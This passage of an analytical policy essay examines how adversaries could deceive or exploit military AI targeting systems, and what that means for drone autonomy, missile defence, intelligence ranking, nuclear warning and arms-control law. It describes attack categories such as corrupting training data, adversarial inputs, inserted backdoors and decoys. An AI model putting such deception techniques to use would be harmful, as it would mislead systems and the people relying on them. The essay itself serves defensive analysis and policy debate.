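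Schneider's first-strike argument is also disputed as a general rule. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that cyber weapons can relieve pressure in some crises and make others worse, depending on the political situation. Schneider later wrote of "potential pockets" of instability where dependence is high and an adversary can exploit it. CNAS found in 2016 that few states, if any, were fully dependent on digital systems, and recommended that the United States keep manual modes, train people to use them and plan campaigns that could continue without the network.

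### Chinese preparation to deceive AI

Chinese military writers have described several ways to attack an opponent's AI. According to Defense One, a May 2025 article in PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army, divides them into attacks on data, algorithms and computing power. Attacks on data include corrupting training examples and using coatings and transmitters to make one vehicle look like another. Attacks on algorithms use inputs designed to confuse a model. Attacks on computing power range from firing missiles at data centres to overloading battlefield computers with electronic noise. A 2024 study by PLA researchers also lists inserting backdoors.

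China's army practises some of this. In a night exercise at the Zhurihe training ground in the Gobi Desert, one side set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. The decoys fooled the other side's sensors and AI-assisted targeting. When that side fired, it revealed the positions of its guns, and it had lost more than half of its firing units by the time the controllers stopped the exercise. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment added a mix of real and fake targets to its drills. Chinese companies sell inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts and camouflage that works against cameras, heat sensors and radar.

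PLA writers also worry about their own systems. In April 2025, PLA Daily warned that commanders could become too dependent on AI, and recommended war games in which officers practise spotting and overruling bad advice.

These sources are good evidence that China expects to fight against AI and is training for it, but poor evidence of whether it is keeping exploits in reserve. Decoys and camouflage don't depend on a secret flaw, and a state that had found one in an American classifier would not describe it in a newspaper. Outside China, an essay on The Forge, an Australian defence website, argues that Australia can't match larger powers' spending on AI and should specialise in breaking their systems, partly by depriving those systems of data and behaving unpredictably.

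### Whether untested exploits would make attackers cautious

An enemy who saves an exploit for years can't be sure it still works. He may have tested it only on an old copy of the software, or in weather unlike that of the battlefield. The American torpedoes carried a secret device, the Mark 6 magnetic exploder, which performed badly when submarines finally used it in combat. *Torpedoes* blames excessive secrecy for hiding defects from the Navy's own officials, and an enemy who tells few people about his exploit could miss its defects for the same reason.

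In the earlier example, the weaker state had an even chance of winning if it was 60 per cent confident in its exploit. Suppose it would start a war only at those odds or better. If the exploit certainly worked when discovered and had an 87 per cent chance of surviving each year, the state's confidence would fall below 60 per cent after four years. If monthly updates each had a 10 per cent chance of breaking the exploit, that would take five months. Ablon similarly advises attackers to rely on a specific flaw only for short-term plans, and to keep a few for each piece of software.

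An attacker can improve its odds by keeping several exploits in reserve. If three exploits each have a 50 per cent chance of working and fail independently, there is an 87.5 per cent chance that at least one will work. They may not fail independently, because the defender could disable all three by deploying a single new model. The attacker therefore needs different kinds of exploit, just as the defender needs different kinds of classifier, to reduce the chance that they all fail together.

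Doubt about whether an exploit will work should discourage a state from starting a war that it could win only with that exploit. It gives much less protection once a war has begun for other reasons, because the attacker then loses little by trying an exploit that might fail. The RAF, for example, would have bombed Hamburg even without Window.

An attacker must also recognize his uncertainty before it can make him cautious. The US Navy trusted its untested torpedoes and resisted its own captains' reports of failures for months. A government that has kept an exploit secret for years, and let few people question it, could easily be just as confident. A defender therefore can't count on the enemy's doubts to prevent an attack.

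## Which military functions can tolerate an exploitable system

A force can still use AI for many jobs even if an adversary may be holding an exploit in reserve. For example, it could let software rank reports but not fire weapons, or let a drone attack without supervision at sea but not over a town.

### Tests for sorting functions

Five questions help to decide how far to trust an exploitable system with a particular job:

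- Can the enemy shape what the system sees?
- Can anyone undo an error?
- How much time does a person have to decide?
- Is a substitute ready?
- Would anyone notice a failure?

Predicting which lorry engines will need new parts is a function that can clearly tolerate an exploitable system. The enemy has little influence over the engine's sensors, and a wrong prediction wastes a part. Mechanics have time to check the predictions, can return to a fixed service schedule, and will notice if a lorry breaks down. Military functions with more at stake usually meet some of these conditions but not others.

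| Function | Enemy can shape the input | Error can be undone | Time for a person to decide | Substitute | Failure noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship defence against missiles | Partly | No | Seconds | Other weapons on board | At once |
| Drone's final approach after losing its link | Yes | No | None | Sometimes | Often not |
| Search for targets in a populated area | Yes | No | Often minutes or hours | Targets chosen by people | Often not |
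| Ranking of intelligence leads | Yes | Usually | Hours or days | Analysts, more slowly | Rarely |
| Warning of nuclear attack | With difficulty | Not after a launch | Minutes | Separate sensors | Perhaps too late |

A shortage of time is a reason both for and against autonomy. Nobody has time to catch an error induced by an adversary, but waiting for a person may do more harm than the error would.

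### Ship defence against missiles

A missile that flies at 300 metres per second covers 25 kilometres in 83 seconds, and one three times as fast covers it in 28. If several arrive together, the crew has only a few seconds for each. CNAS (2021) traces the automation of American air defence to this kind of problem, beginning with the mass kamikaze attacks off Okinawa in 1945. A 2012 Department of Defense directive allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed ships and bases against attacks too urgent or too numerous for people to handle, but did not allow them to select humans as targets.

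To fake a missile on a ship's radar, an enemy needs a decoy that flies like one or a transmitter that imitates the echo, not just paint on a fishing boat. A successful deception usually wastes an interceptor, which can still be dangerous if the ship runs out. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) reports a similar point about drone attacks from Michael Hiatt of the counter-drone company Epirus, who said that commanders on the ground worry less about the cost of each shot than about using up scarce interceptors.

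An exploit that hid a real missile would be worse. A ship could reduce this risk with a simple written rule that treats any fast, low, incoming object as a threat, regardless of the trained classifier's output. The rule would cause more false alarms, which the crew could accept in an empty sea but not near airliners or returning friendly aircraft. Whether the defensive system is tolerable therefore depends on where the ship is, and the captain needs to be able to switch it off.

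### The case for drones that can attack without a link

The best argument for autonomy is that the enemy can attack the link to a human operator. If a drone needs an operator's approval to attack, the enemy can stop it by jamming the radio signal, without understanding its software or finding an exploit. One jammer can stop every drone in range that uses the same frequencies. Better human review wouldn't help, because the operator has nothing to review if the drone's images never arrive. Requiring a link therefore avoids a shared failure from an exploit the enemy might find, but it accepts the risk of a shared failure from jamming, which the enemy already knows how to do.

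CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* gives the best-known figures for the benefits of autonomy. Autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that successfully engaged their targets from about 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so a unit often needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The 10–20 per cent baseline may be too low for experienced pilots. According to The Christian Science Monitor, a Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that most units hit 30–50 per cent of their targets and that only new pilots fell as low as 10 per cent. With that higher baseline, autonomy might double the success rate rather than quadruple it, which would still be a large gain.

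More recent accounts agree that AI guidance works. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot called Mex describes a 20-kilometre strike on an apparent Russian tank that would have been impossible without it. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) argues that such guidance has largely solved the jamming problem.

A link can also fail without enemy action. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones suddenly lost much of their access to Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's satellite internet service. "Some missions failed, and we lost drones because communications were cut off," a regimental commander says in AP's *What to know about Starshield and why its disruption rattled Ukraine's forces* (2026). The commander said the shutdown lasted one day, but *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) quotes soldiers who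 said a month later that their drones still could not use the service above 160 kilometres per hour. SpaceX denied that any restrictions were in place. Whatever the cause, many units lost missions at once because they depended on the same link.

ARI accepts that lost communications are the strongest case for removing people from the immediate decision, but argues that the case against doing so is "built from the same set of facts". When a link fails, nobody can stop an error that the enemy has induced. An enemy with an exploit also has another reason to jam, because jamming cuts off the operator who might have noticed the deception.

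The scale of Ukraine's drone campaign strengthens this reply. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet munitions in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting software from a single American company. An exploit against that software could affect a large part of the campaign.

Ukraine's experience is better evidence for letting a drone finish an attack than for letting it choose a target. CSIS reports that people still made the engagement decisions, so the success rates mostly measure how often drones reached targets that a person had picked.

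### Expected losses with and without a required link

Suppose a force sends 100 drones against 100 enemy vehicles, and the enemy jams 60 of the drones. Drones with a working link hit their targets 75 per cent of the time, and their operators prevent any strike on the wrong object.

If the force requires a link, the 60 jammed drones give up. If it doesn't, they search and attack by themselves:

- If the enemy has no exploit, 75 per cent of them hit a real target and 5 per cent hit something else.
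- If the enemy has an exploit, none of them hits a real target and half hit something else.

The enemy has a 10 per cent chance of holding an exploit. If a link is required, 30 vehicles are hit and 70 escape. If the requirement is dropped, an average of 29.5 escape, but there are 5.7 wrong strikes. Dropping the requirement therefore stops about seven more vehicles for every wrong strike it causes.

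The table counts each escaped vehicle as a loss of 1 and varies the harm done by a wrong strike.

| Harm of a wrong strike | Chance that the enemy has an exploit | Expected loss, link required | Expected loss, no link required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (empty desert) | 10% | 70 | 29.5 |
| 0 (empty desert) | 50% | 70 | 47.5 |
| 5 (some civilians nearby) | 10% | 70 | 58 |
| 5 (some civilians nearby) | 50% | 70 | 130 |
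| 20 (a town) | 10% | 70 | 143.5 |

Whether autonomy is better than requiring a link depends on how much harm a wrong strike would do. In empty desert, autonomy is better even if there is a 50 per cent chance that the enemy has an exploit, because a drone that attacks a wooden decoy achieves no less than one that gives up. In a town, a 10 per cent chance of an exploit makes autonomy about twice as bad as requiring a link. The share of drones jammed affects how much better one rule is, but not which one, because both rules treat drones with working links in the same way.

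The 75 per cent success rate is a high estimate for drones that have to find their own targets. If only 40 per cent of the jammed drones hit a real target, dropping the requirement stops fewer than four additional vehicles for each wrong strike.

### Limits on target, area and time

A force can also limit a jammed drone to targets that a person has already chosen. Under the 2012 directive, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft could not select and engage new targets after losing contact. Tan describes early versions of the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, that could pursue a selected target after losing their data link. ARI quotes the analyst Paul Scharre's related point that people need only authorise targets, since homing missiles already steer themselves.

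This rule keeps most of the benefit in the worked example. Suppose operators have chosen targets for 40 of the 60 drones before the jamming starts. Those 40 continue, hitting the right target 75 per cent of the time and something else 1 per cent of the time. If the enemy has an exploit, those rates become 50 and 10 per cent. On average, 41 vehicles escape and there are 0.8 wrong strikes. The rule stops 29 more vehicles than a required link would, with less than one additional wrong strike.

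The enemy can respond by jamming drones before an operator has chosen a target. CSIS reports that Ukrainian drones can lock on from about a kilometre away in combat, so the jammer has to work beyond that distance. A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour takes 36 seconds to cover the last kilometre. In that time a bus could pull up beside the target, and nobody would be able to call off the attack.

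Limiting where and how long a drone operates can reduce the number of wrong objects it might meet. Senator Gallego (2026), in a letter to Hegseth, describes Pentagon policy as ensuring that autonomous weapons work only within a set area and that someone can terminate their use. But a radio command to stop can't get through jamming, so a drone that may lose its link needs a built-in timer. It also needs to know its position to stay within its area, and because jammers can send false GPS signals, a limit that depends on GPS could fail at the same time as the link. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) describes drones that instead find their position by recognising the ground below. This method is harder to jam, but it gives the enemy another image system to deceive.

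Making a drone return when it loses contact protects civilians and may save the drone, but it also lets the enemy stop the mission by jamming. This matters less for surveillance, since the drone can try again the next day, than for missile defense, where an interceptor that turns back lets the incoming missile through.

The Modern War Institute proposes that a drone's permissions should "contract immediately, but recover deliberately" as conditions change. The drone would lose the freedom to choose targets as soon as its link or navigation became unreliable, and would regain it only after gathering evidence that both were sound. The delay would make it harder for an enemy to restore that freedom with a few seconds of convincing false signals.

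A better link may remove the need to choose. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that fibre-optic drones make up 70 per cent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about 20 per cent. But the cable cannot reach the 200 kilometres that a Hornet can fly.

### Searching for targets in a populated area

Limits on area and target type failed to protect civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that a Russian drone without an antenna killed three people at a petrol station. Ukrainian investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the station and its onboard computer selected the final target. According to The Insider, the drone had reportedly been trained to recognise propane tanks, but failed to get round a building and exploded nearby.

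The drone had a specific destination and a narrow type of target, but people had chosen a destination full of civilians. Nothing suggests that anyone deceived the drone. Its computer was unencrypted, so investigators could examine its stored terrain images and the code that showed what it would attack. A defender could use that information to start looking for exploits in private.

An exploitable targeting system is a poor choice for populated areas, even with better limits on its use. The enemy can park beside civilians or make civilian vehicles look military, and a commander who sees a burning van may wrongly record a successful strike. Decisions are usually less urgent than in missile defence, because a person can watch a building or a parked vehicle for longer. If a target is about to escape and the communications link has failed, letting it go will often do less harm than letting the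 system strike.

### Ranking intelligence leads

An agency can correct a bad ranking the next day if an analyst notices it. But nobody reads the reports at the bottom of the list, so an enemy who learns how to make genuine warnings look unimportant could hide them there without any visible failure.

Random checks are a precaution that requires little extra work. Suppose software ranks 10,000 leads a day and analysts read the top 500. The enemy pushes 20 important leads into the other 9,500. If analysts also read 100 of those at random, they have a 19 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 20 each day, and about a 95 per cent chance over two weeks if the deception continues. The checks probably won't catch a deception used only once, just before an attack. An agency can therefore use an exploitable model to save analysts' time, but it shouldn't treat a lack of important leads in the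 top 500 as evidence that nothing is happening.

### Warning of nuclear attack

The same weakness is far more dangerous in nuclear warning. Danks's essay in IEEE Spectrum points out that AI can influence a nuclear decision without authority to launch. Software may have to filter what leaders see, with nobody able to catch an error that an adversary has induced. A law that reserves the launch decision for a person doesn't correct the information that person receives.

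Real attacks are so rare that even a good warning system's alarms will mostly be false. If an attack has a 0.1 per cent chance in a given year and a false alarm has a 10 per cent chance, an alarm has only about a 1 per cent chance of being real. A second sensor helps a great deal if it rarely repeats the first one's mistakes. If it confirms only one false alarm in 1,000, an alarm from both is about 91 per cent likely to be real. But if both sensors feed the same model and the second confirms one false alarm in ten, the likelihood falls to 9 per cent, even though leaders would see two matching warnings in either case.

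Kunertova recommends that NATO diversify its early-warning systems, and this example suggests keeping their software separate as well as their sensors. AI could usefully direct officers to raw radar or satellite data, but letting its summary replace that data would be dangerous. Nuclear forces that can survive an attack are a better answer to the shortage of time than faster software, because they allow a state to wait for better evidence. A state that must launch before the missiles land has to act on whatever its screens show.

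### The cost of restraint

Restraint is a greater disadvantage when the opponent doesn't share it. At the conference Barrett covered, speakers from defence companies warned about fast and reckless enemy AI that may lack the same human oversight. They have counter-drone products to sell, but Ukraine already faces versions of this problem. SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered Terminator Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* reports that Ukrainian rules require a person to verify a target before a strike. The drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy said, "I would love to operate without that restriction." He also claimed that Ukrainian drones have selected and killed people by themselves in a test, but Kyiv has not officially confirmed this, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

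In the worked example, a force that sends 100 drones hits 30 vehicles if the drones must have a link and an average of 70.5 if they don't, so it would need about 235 drones to get the same result with the link. The force might be able to afford the extra drones, but each piloted strike in Ukraine takes three to six people, and no number of drones would be enough if the enemy could jam them all. If jammed drones could continue to targets that people had already chosen, the force would need only about 120, so it could avoid most of the increase without letting drones choose their own targets.

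Commanders can also save time without removing people from the decision. Kunertova recommends giving them authority in advance for situations when time is short. If headquarters takes ten minutes to approve a strike and the operator takes ten seconds, letting a local commander approve it saves far more time than removing the operator.

An opponent's lack of restraint matters most when both sides are competing on speed, as in missile defence. It is a much weaker reason to copy everything the opponent does. For example, autonomous Ukrainian drones over a Russian city would not have protected the people at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia.

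### Forces that can fight without AI

A force can accept more risk from an exploitable system if it has another way to fight. Kunertova advises NATO to keep rehearsed secondary systems for passing information instead of making a digital copy of every procedure. The same reasoning supports keeping artillery, crewed aircraft and remotely piloted drones as alternatives to autonomous weapons.

These forces cost money that could have bought more autonomous weapons. Suppose a force that spends everything on AI has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war if its systems work and a 20 per cent chance if the enemy has an exploit. Moving some of the money into forces that don't need AI changes those figures to 85 and 50 per cent. The mixed force is more likely to win if the chance that the enemy has an exploit is above one in seven. It also reduces the enemy's chance of winning with an exploit from 80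 per cent to 50, which weakens the temptation to strike first that Schneider describes.

A fallback works only if troops keep practicing it. According to CSIS, soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, whereas manual flying used to take extensive practice. Quick training is a great advantage in a long war, but a unit that has trained only with the AI on may have no one who can fly manually when commanders need to turn it off. Commanders may need to do so before anyone knows what has gone wrong because, as Kunertova notes, foreign interference in a complex system can be hard to distinguish from an accident.

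The fallback must also not depend on whatever has just failed. Piloted drones could replace autonomous ones after an enemy exploits the autonomous drones' classifier, but piloted drones that all relied on Starshield would have been little help in October 2026.

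## Vulnerability to attack as a reason for human control in law and policy

A force can keep a rehearsed fallback or limit where its drones attack, but it can also drop either precaution when a war goes badly. Laws and official policies are partly an attempt to prevent that. Someone who writes such a rule, and accepts that an enemy can fool a weapon, can respond in three ways:

- require the weapon to resist deception, and its owner to test it against an enemy who adapts
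- require people to keep control of the weapon
- ban the weapon, either everywhere or for certain uses

Requiring robustness against attack makes sense if developers can find and fix most exploits. Requiring human control makes sense if people would prevent many of the errors that remain. A ban makes sense if neither precaution is enough, or if the weapon would be wrong even if it worked perfectly. Most existing rules address deception by calling for robustness. Many also call for human control, but usually for reasons other than deception.

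### The American directive

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its definition of failure covers "jamming, spoofing, decoys, other enemy countermeasures", as well as coding errors and enemy infiltration of suppliers. Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Developers must make AI in weapons resilient to adversarial attacks, and testers must confirm that it can be quickly reprogrammed with new data.

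Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before troops receive them. A weapon may need fresh approval if its algorithms or the enemy's expected countermeasures change substantially.

These are all duties to make weapons robust. The directive is much less specific about human control. Commanders and operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to a weapon's use, but the directive does not define "appropriate". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, and the same is true of the current one. A commander could exercise the required judgment by deciding when and where to send a weapon that then finds its own targets.

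Under the directive, minimising failure does not mean seeking "the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". The Pentagon therefore treats deception as one of several risks to reduce to an acceptable level and weigh against the mission. This approach is reasonable for a risk that somebody can estimate, but harder to apply to a secret exploit.

In the 2012 version, the Department of Defense called for measures to "ensure" that a weapon worked against adaptive adversaries. The current version calls for measures that "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre (2023) describes as a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no known test can rule out an exploit, but nobody has attached a number to "sufficient". The current version also omits the rule that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft must not pick new targets after losing contact. A drone designed to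 pick new targets in that situation now counts as an autonomous weapon, so senior officials can approve it.

The directive has some gaps that an enemy could benefit from:

- It doesn't cover systems that are not weapons. That probably excludes Maven, although a false target on Maven's map can lead to a wrong strike just as a drone's own mistake can.
- The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review in cases of urgent military need. Such a need is most likely at the start of a war, when an enemy has the best reason to use a reserve exploit. The waiver does not extend to the separate rules on testing.
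- Fresh approval could slow repairs. If approval took a month and the enemy changed his countermeasures every two weeks, as in Ukraine, the approved version would always be out of date. Officials could approve a broad range of updates in advance, but they would then have examined fewer of the changes themselves.

Supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against missiles and other objects do not need senior review. This exemption is reasonable if ship defence is one of the more tolerable uses of a system that an adversary can exploit.

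Human Rights Watch (2023), which opposes autonomous weapons and campaigns for a treaty, cites the directive's list of causes of failure as recognition of "numerous weaknesses and risks" in these weapons. The Pentagon and its critics largely agree about how an enemy might defeat an autonomous weapon, but disagree about whether engineering and testing are an adequate response.

### International principles and allied policies

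Most international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles. Under one of them, states that develop or acquire new weapons should consider safeguards, including cyber-security against "hacking or data spoofing". Under another, humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The danger of deception is therefore a reason for safeguards in these principles. Human responsibility is based on accountability, so it would be required even for a machine that nobody could fool.

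The political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 has a similar emphasis. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but it is not binding. It calls for rigorous testing, training to help people avoid automation bias, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. An early draft called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out.

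NATO's 2021 AI strategy addresses enemy interference more directly, warning that others will try to exploit defects in allied AI and treating protection against this as a matter of reliability. Britain's 2022 policy calls for AI that is robust and secure, and separately for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Setting a weapon's limits beforehand can count as such involvement. Britain gives the example of defending a ship against hypersonic missiles, where real-time supervision might be too slow.

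The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, goes furthest. Since 2021 it has recommended banning both autonomous weapons that target people and autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it wants human supervision and limits on targets, area, duration and the presence of civilians.

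The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons comes closest to basing a prohibition on adversarial brittleness, but its scope depends on how strictly the word "sufficiently" is read. A strict reading would ban every weapon that relies on a trained classifier, because nobody can predict how the classifier will respond to every input an enemy might choose. If the word is read loosely, any weapon that had passed ordinary tests would be allowed, even one with a serious flaw that an enemy could exploit.

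| Policy | Duty to make systems robust | Duty to keep human control | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense directive | Detailed | "Appropriate" judgment | None |
| 2019 guiding principles | Safeguards to consider | Human responsibility | None |
| 2023 political declaration | Testing and safeguards | Training and a way to switch off | None |
| NATO strategy | Protection from interference | Human responsibility and a way to switch off | None |
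| British policy | Robust and secure AI | "Context-appropriate" involvement | Weapons without such involvement |
| ICRC position | Mainly through predictability | Supervision and limits on use | Unpredictable weapons and those that target people |

Even voluntary principles have lost some support. At the third summit on responsible military AI, held in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a non-binding document that affirmed human responsibility and called for risk assessment and testing, but the United States and China did not endorse it.

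### The November 2026 review conference

The CCW's expert group spent three years on possible elements of an agreement and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a United Nations meeting. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. This description applies regardless of how reliably the weapon performs these functions, so a weapon made harder to fool would still fall within it.

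The group's work was supposed to prepare for a treaty. In August, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Midway through the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November, the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort, according to the legal news service JURIST.

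The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus, and the United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. Neither country's position depends on how easily an enemy can fool these weapons.

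*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed as the talks ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. Most states had wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. At about 2 a.m. they were considering a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected, and by 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the proposal no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

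The expert group will therefore spend 2027 and 2028 elaborating an instrument, and states will decide later whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward". It is some progress, since the previous mandate was only to "consider and formulate" a set of elements (United Nations, 2025). But any state can still block a binding result. Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that states will have to pursue one outside the CCW. Such a treaty could set a standard for the states that joined, but it would not bind the United States or Russia if they stayed out.

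### The Senate's defence bill for 2027

The United States could still adopt binding rules of its own. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. The draft would turn parts of the directive into law. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy, according to the Arms Control Association.

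The bill repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does more to explain it. Autonomous weapons would have to:

- allow a human operator to supervise them
- include a way to intervene or end an attack
- have fail-safe mechanisms that permit manual control
- give the people in charge enough data to monitor them
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target

The draft would write the directive's senior review into law. It would also make the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration wants to cut by two-thirds, responsible for ensuring that these weapons work against "adaptive adversaries".

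The proposed supervision rule could be hard to reconcile with drones that continue after jamming cuts their link. One reading would require a working link throughout the attack, which would let the enemy stop American drones with a jammer. Another would require supervision only until the link failed, with a timer or a fixed area limiting the drone after that. In the earlier example of 60 jammed drones, the second reading would preserve most of the benefit of autonomy if people had already chosen the targets.

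The bill's proposed repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses could be one of its more useful measures against exploits. One report of a drone mistaking a painted tank for a tractor looks like an ordinary error, but twenty similar reports from different units would suggest that the enemy had found an exploit. The repository would help only if people recognised the errors and reported them quickly. It would also need good security, because an enemy could use the records to look for exploits.

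Other sections of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) are also relevant to exploits, including those on a strategy for adversarial AI, an inventory of AI components, alternative models for the Pentagon's generative AI platform, and an assessment of how AI affects troops' skills. An inventory could show that two apparently different weapons use the same base model. Alternative models might provide some design diversity, and the assessment could reveal whether troops can still fight without the software.

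The bill's clearest ban would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee did not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate proposal to ban AI in nuclear targeting. As the Arms Control Association describes it, the clause also leaves military planners free to use AI to filter warnings of an attack, so it would not remove the danger that Danks described.

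None of this appears to have become law by early December 2026. The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9, but a motion to bring it to the Senate floor failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). The House passed its own version that month, mainly along party lines, as Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026) reports. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate committee's draft. The Pentagon memo of 30 November on the Autonomous Warfare Command allowed for the possibility that the legislation would not pass. Even if the Senate passes its bill, negotiators from the two chambers could remove or weaken the rules on autonomy.

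### If machines became as hard to fool as people

Suppose developers eventually build a targeting system that is no easier to deceive than a trained soldier. It resists as many tricks, its exploits are as hard to find, and the enemy can't reuse them more often. The duty to test it would remain, because its owner would need tests to show that it is this hard to deceive and to check again after each update. But the argument for requiring human control because machines are easy to fool would be much weaker.

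If machines became as hard to fool as people, the argument for human control based on vulnerability to attack would not disappear entirely. Suppose a machine and a human reviewer each fall for 10 per cent of an enemy's decoys. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 per cent of decoys fool both, so the reviewer adds a lot of protection despite being no better than the machine. A second machine with the same record and independent mistakes would add just as much. Vulnerability is therefore an argument for a second, different check, which has to be human only while differently built machines keep making the same mistakes.

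As machines improve, the cost of human review could also come to exceed its benefit. The reviewer with a second source in the earlier example caught 90 per cent of wrong targets and mistakenly rejected 5 per cent of real ones. Let *p* be the share of nominated targets that are wrong, and *h* the harm of striking a wrong target compared with sparing a real one. Leaving aside delay, review is worthwhile if

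0.9*ph* > 0.05(1 − *p*)

| Harm of a wrong strike, *h* | Review is worthwhile if wrong targets exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% |
| 5 (some civilians nearby) | 1.1% |
| 20 (a town) | 0.28% |

An error rate of one wrong target in 200 would no longer justify this kind of review where few civilians were present, but it still would in a town. The estimate of *p* has to include exploits the enemy has not yet used. If a system makes no ordinary errors, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the enemy can make a tenth of its nominations wrong, its expected error rate is 0.5 per cent. A town would therefore still need review, even though the system would have a perfect test record.

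Rules that require a person to check individual targets because the software might be wrong therefore depend most on its vulnerability to attack. The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would also lose much of its basis if developers could show how a weapon would behave on inputs an enemy chose. The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people and the 2019 principle on human responsibility would keep most of their basis. The proposed nuclear clause would also keep most of its support, because many people would want an elected leader to decide whether to use nuclear weapons even if a machine were less likely to be deceived.

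### Dignity and accountability

The main arguments for human control that do not depend on error rates concern dignity and accountability. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, made both arguments in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He argued that even if autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war, they might be unacceptable because no adequate system of accountability was possible and because robots should not have the power of life and death over people.

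According to the dignity argument, killing someone is so serious that another person should have to consider it and decide. A machine can't understand what a human life is worth, however accurately it identifies a soldier. The usual objection is that war already kills many people whom nobody considered individually. An artillery crew that fires at a map reference may never know who is there. Supporters can reply that a person at least chose the map reference, but a commander also chooses the area in which a drone will search. Supporters therefore need to explain why it is worse for the drone to select someone in that area than for a shell to hit someone there by chance.

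The dignity and vulnerability arguments for human control would lead to different laws. A law based only on dignity would ban a flawless weapon that selects soldiers but allow an easily fooled one to attack uncrewed boats. A law based only on vulnerability could allow the flawless weapon and would restrict the easily fooled one wherever it might mistake a ferry for a target. Better machines may therefore weaken the case of campaigners who rely mainly on how easily machines are fooled. The dignity argument is more durable, but it has little bearing on missile defence, which isn't aimed at people.

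The philosopher Robert Sparrow set out the accountability argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). If an autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime, he argued, it may be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, who did not choose the act, and pointless to blame the machine. Horowitz would instead hold the commander accountable. A commander who sends a drone into a crowded district knowing that it often mistakes buses for trucks is responsible for taking that risk, much as he would be for using inaccurate artillery.

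Secret exploits make Horowitz's answer less convincing. If the enemy uses a flaw to make a drone attack a bus, and nobody on the commander's side could have discovered that flaw, it is hard to say that the commander accepted that risk. A more robust and predictable machine would make it fairer to hold him responsible. The accountability argument would therefore still apply to better machines, but it would mainly support requiring a named person to decide where and how to use a weapon, with less support for requiring someone to approve every target.

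Adding a human reviewer doesn't guarantee accountability. The officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand after the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown had authority over the launchers but little reliable information. A law that put a person in the loop under similar conditions would provide somebody to blame without giving that person a fair chance to prevent the error.

### The case for performance standards

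Some governments would rather regulate how well a weapon performs than require a person to control it. The American directive is close to this approach, since its testing requirements are far more precise than its standard for human judgment. The case for regulating performance starts from the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm, whatever weapon they use.

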